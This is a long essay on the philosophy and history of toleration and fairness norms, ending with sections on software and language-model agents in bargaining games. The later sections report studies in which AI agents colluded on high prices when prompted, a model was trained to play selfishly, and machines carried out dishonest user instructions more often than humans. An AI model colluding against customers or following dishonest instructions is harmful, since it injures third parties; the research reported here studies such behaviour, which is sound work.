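When the neighbours agree to halve the water, each gives up some of it and gets a secure supply in return. The bargain is harder to see when they leave each other's shrines alone. A man who thinks the rites next door offend God gains nothing when they continue, and he has to hear them every morning. Sentiment also usually supports fairness norms, since people resent cheats, but to be tolerant the man must hold back his disgust and perhaps a sincere fear for his children's souls.

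He does gain something if the other household would otherwise attack his own shrine. But then his tolerance depends on how much he has to fear from them.

### Hobbes and Locke

Hobbes published *Leviathan* just after a civil war in which religion had played a large part. He thought people's actions follow from their opinions, so a sovereign who wants peace must control what people teach in public. He also thought commands could not change people's beliefs. His sovereign therefore regulates worship as far as peace requires and leaves private belief alone. Late in the book, Hobbes says that letting Christians follow whichever teacher they like may be best, provided they don't fight about it. But a sovereign who tolerates sects for the sake of peace has the same reason to ban one if that would bring more peace.

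John Locke's best-known argument, in *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), also appeals to the persecutor's own aims. Locke argues that a ruler who persecutes people to save their souls will fail, because force can get them into church but can't make them believe, and only sincere belief will save them.

Christians had known this argument for over a thousand years, and Augustine had already answered it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he at first agreed that faith must come from within, but later decided that force combined with teaching could free people from error and lead them to sincere belief. He pointed to converts who had changed in this way. Jonathan Proast, an Anglican clergyman, made a similar reply to Locke in 1690, arguing that force can make people consider arguments they would otherwise ignore. The objection is serious, because a neighbour who burned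 the other family's books and sent their children to his own school might well have sincere converts within a generation.

In 1988 the philosopher Jeremy Waldron added that Locke overlooks the victim in this argument. Locke tells the persecutor that he is being irrational, but that is not the complaint of the family whose books he burned. Locke had other arguments, including that the state exists to protect people's civil interests and that the care of the soul is between each person and God. He still refused to tolerate atheists, or Catholics as he understood them, because he thought they endangered the social order.

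### Modern defenders of the truce

A *modus vivendi* is a peace that each side keeps only because, given the balance of power, doing so is in its interest. John Gray defends something like this in *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000). He thinks there are many good ways to live and no common scale on which to rank them, so people shouldn't expect to agree on one set of liberal principles, but they can still look for terms on which to live in peace. John Horton, another defender, uses the term more broadly. He thinks the parties must find the terms acceptable, but their reasons may be partly moral. This makes a modus vivendi more attractive but less purely a matter of self-interest.

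Moehler argues that a purely instrumental morality suits societies whose members disagree deeply about morality but share the goal of lasting peace. In *Minimal Morality* (2018), he proposes two levels of morality. At the first, people who share moral ideals can settle their disputes by those ideals. At the second, people who don't share ideals may pursue their own interests and use their bargaining power, but must let their opponents meet their basic needs where possible. People who can't meet those needs have little to lose by fighting, so the limit helps keep the peace.

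This protects the weaker household from ruin, but it may not protect its shrine, since people can survive without one. It also gives no reason for restraint to a zealot who would rather fight a war than live next door to a heretic.

### An illustration of when tolerance pays

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how far self-interest can support a truce. Two groups compete for power. In each period, the one in power can persecute the other or leave it alone. A group that persecutes gains 1, and its victims lose 3. If both are tolerant, each gets 0.

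Let *p* be a group's chance of being in power in any later period, and suppose that it gives each period 0.8 times the weight of the one before. If it persecutes now, the truce ends for good, as cooperation did under the grim strategy at the well. It gains 1 now. In each later period it can expect to gain *p* from persecuting and lose 3(1 − *p*) from being the victim. The weights on all the later periods add up to 4, so tolerance pays only while

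1 ≤ 4(3(1 − *p*) − *p*)

which means while *p* is no higher than about 0.69.

| Chance of being in power (*p*) | Value of keeping the truce | Value of breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0 | −3 |
| **0.6** | 0 | −1.4 |
| **0.7** | 0 | 0.2 |
| **0.9** | 0 | 3.4 |

If one group or the other is always in power, their chances of holding power add up to 1. Both then have a reason to be tolerant only if each group's chance is between about 0.31 and 0.69. Outside that range, the stronger group does better by persecuting.

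Even when two groups each hold power half the time, tolerance between them can break down if power rarely changes hands. Suppose whoever is in power has a fixed chance of keeping it in the next period. With the same payoffs, the group in power gains by persecuting once that chance exceeds 87.5%, because its victims' eventual turn in power is too far off to deter it.

Whether the truce holds also depends on how strongly people feel. In the original version, with *p* at 0.5, a group keeps the truce only if it values persecuting at no more than 2. People who believe they are saving souls from hell may value it far more.

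Defenders of modus vivendi can draw practical advice from such results. Regular elections and power divided between regions make it harder for any group to feel secure enough to persecute. But in the model, a group that already feels secure has no reason to accept these arrangements.

### Bayle and Forst

Pierre Bayle, a French Protestant living in exile in Rotterdam, published his *Philosophical Commentary* in 1686, the year after his brother died in a French prison. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he argued that reason shows certain moral truths to every sincere person, including atheists, and that religious claims can't override those truths. He didn't rely on the claim that force can't produce belief, because he knew Augustine's arguments well.

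Suppose the neighbour says he may use force because his religion is true. The other household thinks its own religion is true, so it could claim the same permission. Neither can prove its case to the other by reason alone, since both rely on faith. The neighbour is therefore claiming a right for himself that he would deny to someone in the same position. This argument still applies when the other household is too weak to retaliate, so it supports more than a truce.

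Bayle also defended the rights of conscience, even when it is mistaken. But if people must follow their conscience, a sincere persecutor apparently has to persecute. Bayle saw this problem and answered that the persecutor's belief is an error that others should correct. Respect for conscience isn't enough to show that the belief is an error, so he also needs the argument from reciprocity.

The contemporary philosopher Rainer Forst builds on Bayle and distinguishes several conceptions of toleration. Under the *permission conception*, an authority lets a minority live by its beliefs as long as it accepts an inferior position. In *Between Domination and Justice*, Forst describes people tolerated this way as second-class citizens who depend on the monarch for protection. Goethe had this kind of tolerance in mind when he said that to tolerate is to insult. Under the *coexistence conception*, groups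 of roughly equal power agree to a compromise to avoid conflict. Under the *respect conception*, which Forst prefers, citizens who think each other's beliefs badly wrong still regard one another as political equals. They agree that any rule backed by force needs reasons that each could accept as an equal.

This helps with the old puzzle of how it can be right to tolerate what is wrong. Forst separates reasons for objecting to something from reasons for forbidding it. The neighbour may still think the rites are wicked, but that judgement depends on a faith the other household can reasonably reject, so it can't justify force. If the rites foul the well, he can object without mentioning his faith, because dirty water harms everyone.

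Another puzzle is that if tolerance is simply restraint, a racist becomes more tolerant the more he hates people, provided he doesn't act on it. Forst thinks the racist should give up his beliefs, not learn to tolerate the people he hates. This seems right as an account of tolerance as a virtue. But until he gives up those beliefs, the people he hates would probably rather he restrained himself, and a truce can secure that restraint without changing his mind.

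According to *Toleration out of respect?* (2013), Forst claims that only the respect conception avoids such paradoxes. A devout neighbour may reply that it does so by taking sides. He thinks God's command is the best reason there could be, and Forst has ruled it out because unbelievers don't accept it. In *Toleration, power and reason*, Forst responds to a political realist who doubted that anyone can judge such conflicts from above. Forst admits that he assumes a standpoint somewhat above the conflict, but he sees no other way to justify toleration impartially. The neighbour can still refuse to take up that standpoint. If he does, and a stronger believer also refuses it when dealing with him, his only complaint can be that he dislikes how he is treated.

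### Rawls's overlapping consensus

John Rawls thought Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century had at best a modus vivendi, or truce. Both held that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so either would have stopped being tolerant once it was strong enough. He contrasted this with an *overlapping consensus*, in which people accept the same principles of justice for moral reasons found within their different religions and philosophies. A Catholic might believe that God wants faith to be free, and an atheist might value autonomy, so neither has a reason to give up tolerance when their side grows stronger.

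Rawls thought a truce could develop into such a consensus. People who accept tolerance reluctantly may come to value how it works, and their children may adjust their religious views to fit it. This resembles Hume's account of justice, in which people start a practice out of self-interest and later approve of it morally.

Rawls called the result "stability for the right reasons". In *The Well-Ordered Society under Crisis*, Chung questions how stable it would be if some people didn't share those reasons. He imagines two officials changing a constitution. Each can cooperate by proposing fair terms and approving the other's proposal, or defect by trying to impose their own doctrine. An official who is reasonable in Rawls's sense most wants both to cooperate, while an unreasonable one most wants to dominate and defects whatever the other does. In Chung's example, one official is reasonable but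 can't tell whether the other is.

Suppose the second official gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if she alone defects, 0 if both defect, and −3 if she alone cooperates. If 20% of officials are unreasonable and defect while the rest cooperate, she averages 1 by cooperating and 0.8 by defecting. If the unreasonable share rises to 30%, she averages 0.5 by cooperating and 0.7 by defecting. She then defects because she fears being dominated, though she has no wish to dominate anyone.

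In general, if *J* is the value of mutual cooperation to her and *S* is the cost of subjugation, cooperation collapses when the unreasonable share exceeds

(*J* − 1)/(*J* + *S* − 1)

With the numbers above, the threshold is a quarter. Chung assumes that subjugation is worse than justice is good, so the threshold is always below a half. A constitution can therefore fail even when most officials are reasonable. An earlier paper, *The Instability of John Rawls's "Stability for the Right Reasons"* (2017), argues that an arbitrarily small number of unreasonable people can be enough to cause failure if citizens fall even slightly short of common knowledge, in which everyone knows the relevant facts, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on.

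Some of Rawls's followers hope that officials can reassure one another by arguing in terms that every citizen could accept. In Chung's model, the unreasonable official copies this language whenever doing so would get the other official to cooperate, so using it reassures nobody. *Public Reason's Chaos Theorem* adds that shared public reasons leave some questions open, which lets citizens argue for the policies that suit them.

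Brian Kogelmann and Stephen Stich suggested a more demanding test. A Christian official who wants a Hindu colleague's trust could learn enough about Hinduism to give her Hindu reasons for a policy. This takes effort, so it is better evidence of good faith. Chung finds that this test works better than public reason but still has serious limitations. One worry is that an official who badly wants to dominate may be willing to study too.

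*In Search of a Stable Consensus* defends Rawls by arguing that citizens can achieve stability if they reason as members of a community. That might keep a community of such people together, but Chung asks what happens when others join or some members change.

His model shows that people who are tolerant on principle also need some assurance that others will be. It doesn't show that a truce would be safer, since two unreasonable officials would both defect. The model also allows only one round, because constitutional changes are hard to undo, so it leaves out the later retaliation that can deter even selfish people from defecting.

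### The Edict of Nantes

France tried a truce of this kind after 36 years of religious civil war. Musée protestant's *The Edict of Nantes (1598)* sets out the terms on which Henri IV granted toleration to the Huguenots, France's Protestant minority. They could hold public office and take disputes to courts with judges of both religions. But they could worship publicly only in certain places, never in Paris, and had to pay tithes to Catholic priests. A separate warrant gave them 150 places of refuge for eight years, including 51 strongholds with their own garrisons.

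In his introduction to the edict, Henri said he hoped that peace would bring the Protestants back to "the true religion". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the edict as an example of the permission conception, and its terms were unequal. But while the Huguenots had their garrisons, it was also partly a truce between armed groups.

The crown renewed the warrant twice but ended it in 1629, after defeating the Huguenots in war. They then depended on the king's goodwill. Under the model, we would expect persecution to follow, but it took decades. Cardinal Richelieu, the king's chief minister, wanted to reduce the Protestant nobility's power while keeping religious toleration. From 1661, Louis XIV barred Huguenots from most trades and demolished their churches one by one. According to Musée protestant's *The Edict of Fontainebleau*, about twenty churches were still active when he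 revoked the Edict of Nantes in October 1685.

van der Linden (2022), in *The Revocation of the Edict of Nantes*, explains why Louis acted when he did. While France was fighting abroad, forcing the Huguenots to convert risked a second war at home. Treaties in 1678 and 1684 removed much of that risk. Louis had also seen that billeting soldiers in Protestant homes produced large numbers of conversions. So far, this fits the view that tolerance lasts only while persecution is too costly.

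But van der Linden also stresses the role of memory. Catholics and Protestants had each handed down stories of the other side's massacres, and by the 1660s people who had never seen the wars were demanding retribution for them. In the model, the memory of persecution only makes a threat believable, but in France it also made people want revenge, which made persecution more attractive.

About 150,000 of France's 730,000 Protestants had fled by 1700. Many others pretended to be Catholic and worshipped in secret. Some too young to remember the edict fought a guerrilla war in the southern mountains to restore it. The crown recognised Protestant marriages and baptisms in 1787, and the revolutionaries restored Protestant worship two years later. This is good evidence for Locke's claim that force is a poor way to produce belief, although Augustine could reply that Louis relied too much on soldiers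 and too little on teachers.

It is less clear that tolerance would have served Louis's interests. The revocation helped unite his Protestant enemies, but van der Linden reports that the economic losses were limited because Catholics soon took over the Huguenots' trades. If the conversions had lasted, Louis might have judged the policy a success, but the families with soldiers in their houses would still have had the same complaint.

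### Why rulers became tolerant

Johnson and Koyama's *Legal Centralization and the Birth of the Secular State* (2012) explains toleration by the cost of enforcing orthodoxy. In their model, a ruler gains legitimacy by upholding an official religion. A narrow definition of that religion brings more legitimacy but also creates more heretics to find and punish. When a state extends its laws to regions with different beliefs, the old definition turns many more people into heretics, and the ruler may eventually do better to widen it.

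Johnson and Koyama draw part of their evidence from heresy trials in France between 1523 and 1560. Before the king put heresy under the royal courts in 1540, most executions took place in Paris or Provence. Afterwards they spread to almost every region. The Protestant movement kept growing and became better organised, and in 1562 the crown allowed limited Protestant worship. They think it did so because persecution was too great a burden, not because anyone had become more enlightened. Civil war broke out despite this legal concession.

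*Toleration, Persecution, and State Capacity*, the opening chapter of a later book by the same economists, distinguishes this *conditional toleration* from religious liberty. In Frankfurt around 1600, Jews could practise their religion and run many of their own affairs, but they had to live on a single street about twelve feet wide and wear a yellow ring. The city could expel them, and did so temporarily in 1614. The arrangement also didn't protect individuals from their own group. In Barcelona in 1280, the Jewish community's assembly sentenced a young man to death for criticising Judaism, and the Christian authorities carried out the sentence.

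Such arrangements suited weak states, which could leave each group to govern itself. Stronger states wanted to tax and judge everyone by the same rules, and the authors argue that this made religious liberty possible. They doubt that philosophers were mainly responsible. Symmachus, a Roman, had argued in the fourth century that there was more than one road to the truth, but few rulers had acted on it. If arguments were enough, tolerance might have come long before Locke and Bayle.

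Arguments for tolerance may have an effect, but only under favourable conditions. In Cato Unbound's *The Fitful March of Religious Liberty* (2019), Johnson and Koyama accept that a strong state is necessary for religious freedom but not sufficient. China had a powerful state for centuries and closely regulated religion throughout. So state strength alone can't explain why some governments used their power to protect dissenters and others to control them. Ideas about equal rights may explain some of the difference, though this history doesn't show how much.

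### How people judge groups they dislike

Rulers can be tolerant for reasons their subjects don't share. To study tolerance among ordinary people, researchers have to separate it from indifference. John Sullivan, James Piereson and George Marcus did this by asking Americans to name the group they liked least and then say what its members should be allowed to do. In their 1978 national survey, half of respondents said they would let a member give a speech in their city, but only 19% would let one teach in a public school.

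Marcus, Sullivan, Elizabeth Theiss-Morse and Sandra Wood later tested what makes people less tolerant, in experiments reported in *With Malice toward Some* (1995). Participants read about an invented group that wanted to hold a rally and resembled a group they strongly disliked. Some versions described its members as orderly and others as aggressive and untrustworthy. The researchers also varied how likely the group was to gain power. People were less tolerant when the group was described as badly behaved, but its chance of gaining power made little difference.

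That fits poorly with the truce theory, which makes power central. People seem to have responded to signs that the group wouldn't respect the rules, much as players in the ultimatum game respond to a proposer's choices. Still, the groups were fictional, and people might pay more attention to power if a real enemy were close to winning an election.

Evi Velthuis, Maykel Verkuyten and Anouk Smeekes (2021) used Forst's distinction in surveys of Dutch adults and found that tolerance for the sake of peaceful coexistence and tolerance out of respect were separate attitudes. Researchers who ask only a single question about tolerance can easily confuse the two.

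Mikael Hjerm and colleagues (2020) surveyed people in Sweden, then in Sweden again along with Australia, Denmark, Great Britain and the United States. They found three attitudes to difference: accepting that others may live as they wish, respecting their beliefs, and appreciating diversity. Only appreciation seemed able to reduce prejudice. This doesn't count against tolerance as a principle, because a person can sincerely accept his neighbour's right to worship while disliking almost everything about her religion.

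## Fairness norms among software agents that act for people

Gauthier's case for honesty depended on people being able to judge one another's character, but strangers do this rather poorly. Even a person judged correctly can change his mind once he has what he wants. Software might remove both problems. An *artificial agent* is a software system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, either for a user or for itself. Suppose each neighbour lets such an agent run their pump at the well. Self-interest is most likely to support a fair division if the agents are equally powerful and can show each other how they will act.

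### Danielson's moral robots

In *Artificial Morality* (1992), the philosopher Peter Danielson built programs that followed moral rules and entered them in tournaments of games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where they did better than amoral competitors. The Prisoner's Dilemma had only one round, but each program could read the other and work out what it would do.

Gauthier's constrained maximizer, which is meant to cooperate if the other player would cooperate in return, proved hard to program. To predict what the other player will do, it has to run that player's program. If that program is also running the maximizer's program to make the same prediction, neither ever reaches a decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Danielson wrote an approximation that cooperates with copies of itself, though some opponents can still send it into an endless loop.

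He also found a program that earns more, the *reciprocal cooperator*, which cooperates only with players who would defect if it defected. The table shows what each program gets from a single meeting, using the same payoffs as before.

| | Opponent always cooperates | Opponent always defects | Opponent is a constrained maximizer | Opponent is a reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Constrained maximizer** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
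| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The programs differ only in how they treat someone who would never retaliate. Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, gives the example of two merchants, one who charges everyone a fair price and one who does so only for customers who bargain.

Gauthier called the reciprocal cooperator a "moral monster", and Danielson answered that tolerating unconditional cooperators helps cheats. Suppose everyone in a village is either a constrained maximizer or an unconditional cooperator. They all get 3, so nothing stops the unconditional cooperators from becoming more common. Once they are more than half the village, a newcomer who always defects averages more than 3, and cheating spreads. Among reciprocal cooperators, by contrast, an unconditional cooperator gets 0 and soon disappears, which leaves cheats with nobody to exploit.

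Philipps compares this to killing the rabbits in a field to starve the foxes. He thinks that picturing real people in place of the rabbits makes it obvious that the attempt to derive morality from rationality has failed. That is too harsh a judgment of the whole project, because both programs cooperate with anyone who can protect himself. But a self-interested user has no reason to prefer the fair merchant's program to the other. If his agent can identify customers who never haggle, it will earn him more by overcharging them.

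A bully can also benefit from being able to show how he will act. Philipps describes two Dutch farmers whose fields lie behind the same dyke. If neither reinforces it before a storm, both lose their crops. Suppose each gets 3 if they share the work, 0 if the dyke breaks, 5 if only the other works and 1 if he works alone. Game theorists call this game *Chicken*. If one farmer's agent visibly can't do any work, the other farmer can only choose between working alone for 1 and losing his crops for 0, so he does all the work. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same commitment would only lead to mutual defection.

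### Programs that read each other's code

In *Program Equilibrium*, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) found a much simpler way for programs to cooperate. He points out that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In his setup, each player submits a program to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma. One such program cooperates if the other player's program has the same text as its own, and defects otherwise.

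If both neighbours submit this program, the texts match, both programs cooperate and each neighbour gets 3. If B submits a different program, the texts differ and A's program defects, so B gets 1 if his program defects and 0 if it cooperates. B can't do better than 3 by changing his program, and neither can A. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even though the neighbours will never meet again and neither feels guilt.

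The Foole wants to win A's trust and then cheat. He can't do that here, because A's program cooperates on the basis of the text of his program, and that same text determines what his program does. This works only if the program he shows is the one that runs. Tennenholtz assumes that a computer receives both programs and runs them. Without some such arrangement, the Foole could show a cooperative program and run a different one.

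Even a secure arrangement need not be fair. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither user gains by changing only his own. Tennenholtz proves a version of the folk theorem for programs, so they can enforce an unequal bargain as easily as an equal one. One example is the lopsided bargain from the repeated game, in which A averages 4 and B averages 1.5. To sustain it, both neighbours submit a program under which A takes extra water with a probability of one half and B always stops at half. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 1.

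Exact matching is also fragile. If two companies write programs that do the same thing but one program has an extra space in its text, both will defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes agents that look for proofs about each other instead. The simplest cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects.

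Two such agents cooperate rather than wait for each other forever. If the statement that both cooperate were provable, each agent would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The agents can prove this about themselves, and Löb's theorem in logic says that whenever a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, it can prove the statement. So each agent finds the proof and cooperates. Their texts can differ, and neither ever cooperates with an opponent that defects.

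Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that is easier to build. With some small probability, such as 5%, it cooperates. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, but eventually one of the simulations cooperates without simulating further, and each one above it copies that move. This avoids Danielson's endless loops but lets a program that always defects gain slightly. Such a program gets 1.2 on average, which is slightly more than 1 but far less than the 3 available from cooperating.

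All these programs are simple enough for another program to analyse or run. Most new AI agents are built on neural networks, which contain billions of numbers, and nobody can yet tell from those numbers whether the network will keep a bargain. An agent could simulate another company's model if it had a copy, but companies rarely hand out copies of their best models. So for now an agent will probably have to rely on outside assurance about what the other agent can and can't do.

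### An AI that cannot cheat

In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, the economists Ao and Wu (2026) ask what would happen if people could buy that assurance. In their model, strangers meet at random and play a single Prisoner's Dilemma through AI agents. Each person chooses either a "moral" AI, which can only cooperate, or an unconstrained one, which does what its user wants. Each can see which kind of AI the other person uses, but not what the other person is like.

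Some people are selfish, and the rest are *conditional cooperators*, who get a benefit *b* from mutual cooperation on top of their ordinary payoff. The ordinary payoffs are *T* for cheating a cooperator, *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection and *S* for being cheated. With the usual values of *T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *S* = 0, and with *b* = 3, a conditional cooperator values mutual cooperation at 6 and cheating a cooperator at 5, so she would rather cooperate with a cooperator than cheat him.

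Without any AI, she has to guess what the other person will do. If he cooperates with probability *q*, she gets 6*q* on average by cooperating and 5*q* + (1 − *q*) by defecting. Cooperating is at least as good when *q* is at least

κ = (*P* − *S*)/(*R* + *b* − *T* + *P* − *S*) = 1/(3 + 3 − 5 + 1) = 0.5

Selfish people always defect. So if fewer than half the population are conditional cooperators, the cooperators defect too, and nobody can tell that they would have preferred to cooperate.

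The moral AI changes this because it makes cooperation credible. Suppose 30% of people are conditional cooperators and one of them adopts it. Other conditional cooperators can see that she will cooperate, so they do the same and she gets 6. Selfish people exploit her and she gets 0. Her average is 1.8, which is better than the 1 she would get if everyone defected. In general, the first adopter gains if the share of conditional cooperators is above

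(*P* − *S*)/(*R* + *b* − *S*) = 1/6

Between a sixth and a half, the moral AI produces cooperation that would not otherwise happen. Not every conditional cooperator adopts it, because those who keep an unconstrained AI can still cooperate with adopters and are at less risk of exploitation.

Selfish people never adopt it, and they profit most from it. The table leaves out the extra benefit *b* and counts only material payoffs.

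| Conditional cooperators in the population | Proportion of them using the moral AI | Conditional cooperators' average payoff | Selfish people's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **40%** | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| **30%** | 53% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| **20%** | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| **1/6** | 0% | 1 | 1 |

Ao and Wu assume that preferences spread if the people who have them do well materially. Selfishness therefore becomes more common until only a sixth of the population are conditional cooperators, at which point nobody wants the moral AI any more. The AI's own success causes this loss of demand and leaves fewer cooperative people than there were before it went on sale.

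This decline stops sooner if the AI's constraint is harder to see. If people can identify a stranger's AI only half the time, adoption ends when a third of the population are still conditional cooperators. The decline goes further if the AI occasionally lets its user cheat. With a failure rate of 10%, the moral AI remains worth using until conditional cooperators fall to about 15.5% of the population, because its users still win people's trust but can sometimes exploit it.

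These results depend heavily on people having to deal with whomever they meet. Ao and Wu also consider the case where people can inspect each other's AI and refuse to deal. Suppose each person gets 2 if either refuses. If everyone else uses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't, a selfish person gets 3 by using it and 2 by keeping his freedom to cheat, so self-interest alone gives him a reason to adopt it. Selfish people and conditional cooperators then both earn 3, so selfishness no longer spreads.

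But this is only one of the possible equilibria. Selfish people still do better in some equilibria where people don't expect others to insist on the moral AI, and conditional cooperators don't do better in any equilibrium. The right to refuse can therefore stop the decline but can't reverse it. It also helps only those who are able to use it. The neighbours share a single well, so neither can refuse to deal with the other and find a better partner.

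People would need a reliable way to see what an agent will refuse to do. Ao and Wu mention the Agent2Agent protocol, a standard under which each agent publishes a card giving details such as its provider and version. The card doesn't certify how the agent will behave, and if it did, a dishonest user would have a motive to fake the certification.

### How language models play

Many new agents run on *language models*, systems trained on huge amounts of text to predict and produce text. Researchers have had these models play the same games as people. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and compared it with 112 people from an earlier study by Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger. The model played 50 sessions of 18 games each, with no memory between games.

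In their Prisoner's Dilemma, the second player sees the first player's choice before choosing. In their ultimatum game, the proposer offers either an equal split or a fixed unequal one, and if the other player refuses, both end up with 10 points. The last two columns of the table are for versions of GPT-4o that the researchers trained further, as explained below.

| | People | GPT-4o | Trained to be selfish | Trained to be Kantian |
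|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperates first** | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma: returns cooperation** | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| **Trust game: sends the money** | 44% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| **Trust game: returns a share** | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| **Ultimatum game: offers an equal split** | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| **Ultimatum game: accepts an unequal split** | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

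GPT-4o cooperated far more than the people did, but calculated self-interest doesn't seem to explain why. It cooperated almost as often when the gains were small as when they were large, while people responded to the difference. It also predicted that only about half of other players would cooperate first, though it nearly always did so itself.

In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, the model's choices fit a strong dislike of being ahead (a β of 0.61, compared with 0.24 for people) and almost no dislike of being behind (an α of 0.04, compared with 0.16). Lu and colleagues warn against reading these numbers, which only summarise the model's choices, as its real preferences.

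Imitation of human text is a better explanation, though a model that copied how people behave would have cooperated much less. The model may instead have copied what people say one ought to do, since books and websites contain far more praise for cooperation than confessions of cheating. But o3-mini and o4-mini, two small OpenAI models designed for math and coding, hardly ever cooperated in the same games. They also predicted little cooperation from others, so their choices do look calculated. These models were presumably also trained on a great deal of human text, which suggests that the later stages of training account for much of the difference. GPT-4o's training to be helpful and harmless may have made it generous even when generosity lowered its own payoff. Comparing the same model before and after that training would test this more directly.

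### Training a model to be selfish or Kantian

Lu and colleagues first told GPT-4o to be self-interested, but it kept cooperating. They then trained two versions of it, each on 400 worked examples from the Prisoner's Dilemma. The answers in one set maximized the player's own payoff, while those in the other followed Alger and Weibull's *homo moralis* with a degree of morality of 0.5, halfway between purely selfish and fully Kantian.

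After training, the selfish version never returned cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while the Kantian version usually did. The main exception was a game in which players got 45 each if both cooperated, but a player who cheated a cooperator got 90 and left the other with 10. There the Kantian version returned cooperation only 32% of the time. This is good reasoning under the Kantian formula, because each player is equally likely to move first or second. If everyone cooperated when moving first and cheated when moving second, they would average 50 instead of 45.

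However, neither version applied its principle consistently in the other games. In the most unequal version of the ultimatum game, the responder could accept 15 points or refuse and get 10. A selfish player should accept, but the selfish version refused every time. Lu and colleagues explain that a Kantian player should accept too, but the Kantian version did so only 2% of the time. Perhaps the models had learned what to do in one game and relied on something else, such as a common human dislike of bad offers, when the game changed.

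The researchers also had the models set prices for two competing firms. When the instructions hinted at collusion, all three versions charged more than the competitive price, and the untrained GPT-4o came close to the monopoly price. The Kantian version charged the least. This may help customers, but it is hard to derive from the formula, because a seller who counts only his own profit and asks what he would earn if the other seller did the same should want both prices to be high. In training, the model may have learned a general idea of moral behaviour instead of the exact rule.

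The pricing experiment also shows why cooperation between agents isn't always fair. Two sellers who keep their prices high are cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and their customers pay more as a result. A contractarian can object only if the customers are parties to the bargain and have something to offer or withhold, while a contractualist can object on the customers' behalf even if they meet neither condition.

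### Sharing a resource

Experiments with more than two agents more closely resemble the problem of the well. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Giorgio Piatti and colleagues had groups of language models fish from a shared lake. After each month's fishing, the remaining fish multiplied up to a limit, so a group could fish indefinitely unless it took too many. Most groups of the models of that time failed to sustain the fish population, and even the best model succeeded in fewer than 54% of runs.

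The groups did much better when the researchers told the agents what would happen to the lake if everyone caught more than a certain amount. This resembles the universalization that Levine and colleagues found in people's judgements about fishing. But the agents also no longer had to work out how much fishing the lake could sustain. A purely selfish agent could use that information too, so the result doesn't show that the models had become more moral.

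Another approach is to build the sentiment into the agents. Edward Hughes and colleagues (2018) gave inequity aversion to agents that learn by trial and error. Using a version of Fehr and Schmidt's formula, they subtracted points from an agent's reward when its recent earnings differed from those of the others. In one game, apples grew only if agents spent time cleaning a river, and agents that lost points for earning more than others learned to do their share of the cleaning. In another, apples grew back only if agents left enough of them on the trees, and agents that lost points for earning less than others learned to punish those that took too many.

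These sentiments helped because a selfish learner has trouble connecting an empty orchard with what it picked much earlier, whereas the penalty for inequality is immediate. Frank similarly argued that guilt could help people by outweighing an immediate temptation. But the designers chose these agents' sentiments, so nobody has to explain how the sentiments survived competition from agents without them.

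### Whose reason it is

The self-interested argument for these norms applies to the user. A neighbour should submit Tennenholtz's program because he then gets a payoff of 3 instead of 1. The program itself compares two texts and has no reason of its own to be fair.

This removes a difficulty that Gauthier never quite overcame. He had to show that a person who has acquired a useful disposition should still act on it when cheating would be more profitable. A user only has to choose the program, which then acts as it was written to. But the argument justifies no more fairness than the user needs. It gives the user reason to choose an honest agent for dealing with people who can inspect it and refuse to deal with a dishonest one, but a reciprocal cooperator for dealing with people who can't protect themselves.

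Unlike Tennenholtz's program, a language model can produce arguments for what it does, but these aren't good evidence that it has reasons of its own. Lu and colleagues' training examples included a short justification of each answer, so a model trained on them would learn to give selfish or Kantian explanations along with the choices. It might still have reasons, but to find out we would need to know whether anything matters to it, and we can't learn that from games.

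If an agent had aims of its own, Gauthier's argument would apply to it directly, and it could object, as Hobbes's Foole did, that breaking a bargain is sometimes rational. It would have a reason to keep its bargains as long as others could tell what it was going to do. Its user, and anyone dealing with it, would probably feel safer with an agent that was unable to cheat than with one that was honest only because honesty had served its aims so far.

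Users may also want less fairness from their agents than they would show in person. Ao and Wu cite experiments by Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025), in which people asked for more dishonesty when they could give a machine a general goal than when they had to spell out each action. The machines also carried out fully dishonest instructions much more often than human assistants did. A user can tell his agent to get the best price and never ask how it did so, much as Dana's dictators preferred not to know what their choice cost the other player.

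## Parties with little bargaining power: the weak, animals, and humans beside stronger AI

Suppose a third family lives near the well, too frail to help clear the silt and too weak to damage the pump if the others shut them out. The two stronger households can split the water evenly between themselves and lose nothing by giving the third family none. Self-interest can give the stronger households a reason to be fair to each other, but it is hard to see how it gives them a reason to be fair to people who can neither help nor hurt them.

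This is an old objection to basing fairness on mutual advantage. Hume described the problem, but he presented it as a consequence of his theory rather than an argument against it.

### Gentleness without justice

In *Of Justice*, a section of the *Enquiry*, Hume argues that justice owes all its merit to being useful. In a starving, besieged city, for example, rules of property would save nobody, so people could ignore them. He then imagines rational creatures who live among us but are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. Humanity would require us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us. They would have no property of their own, because "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions."

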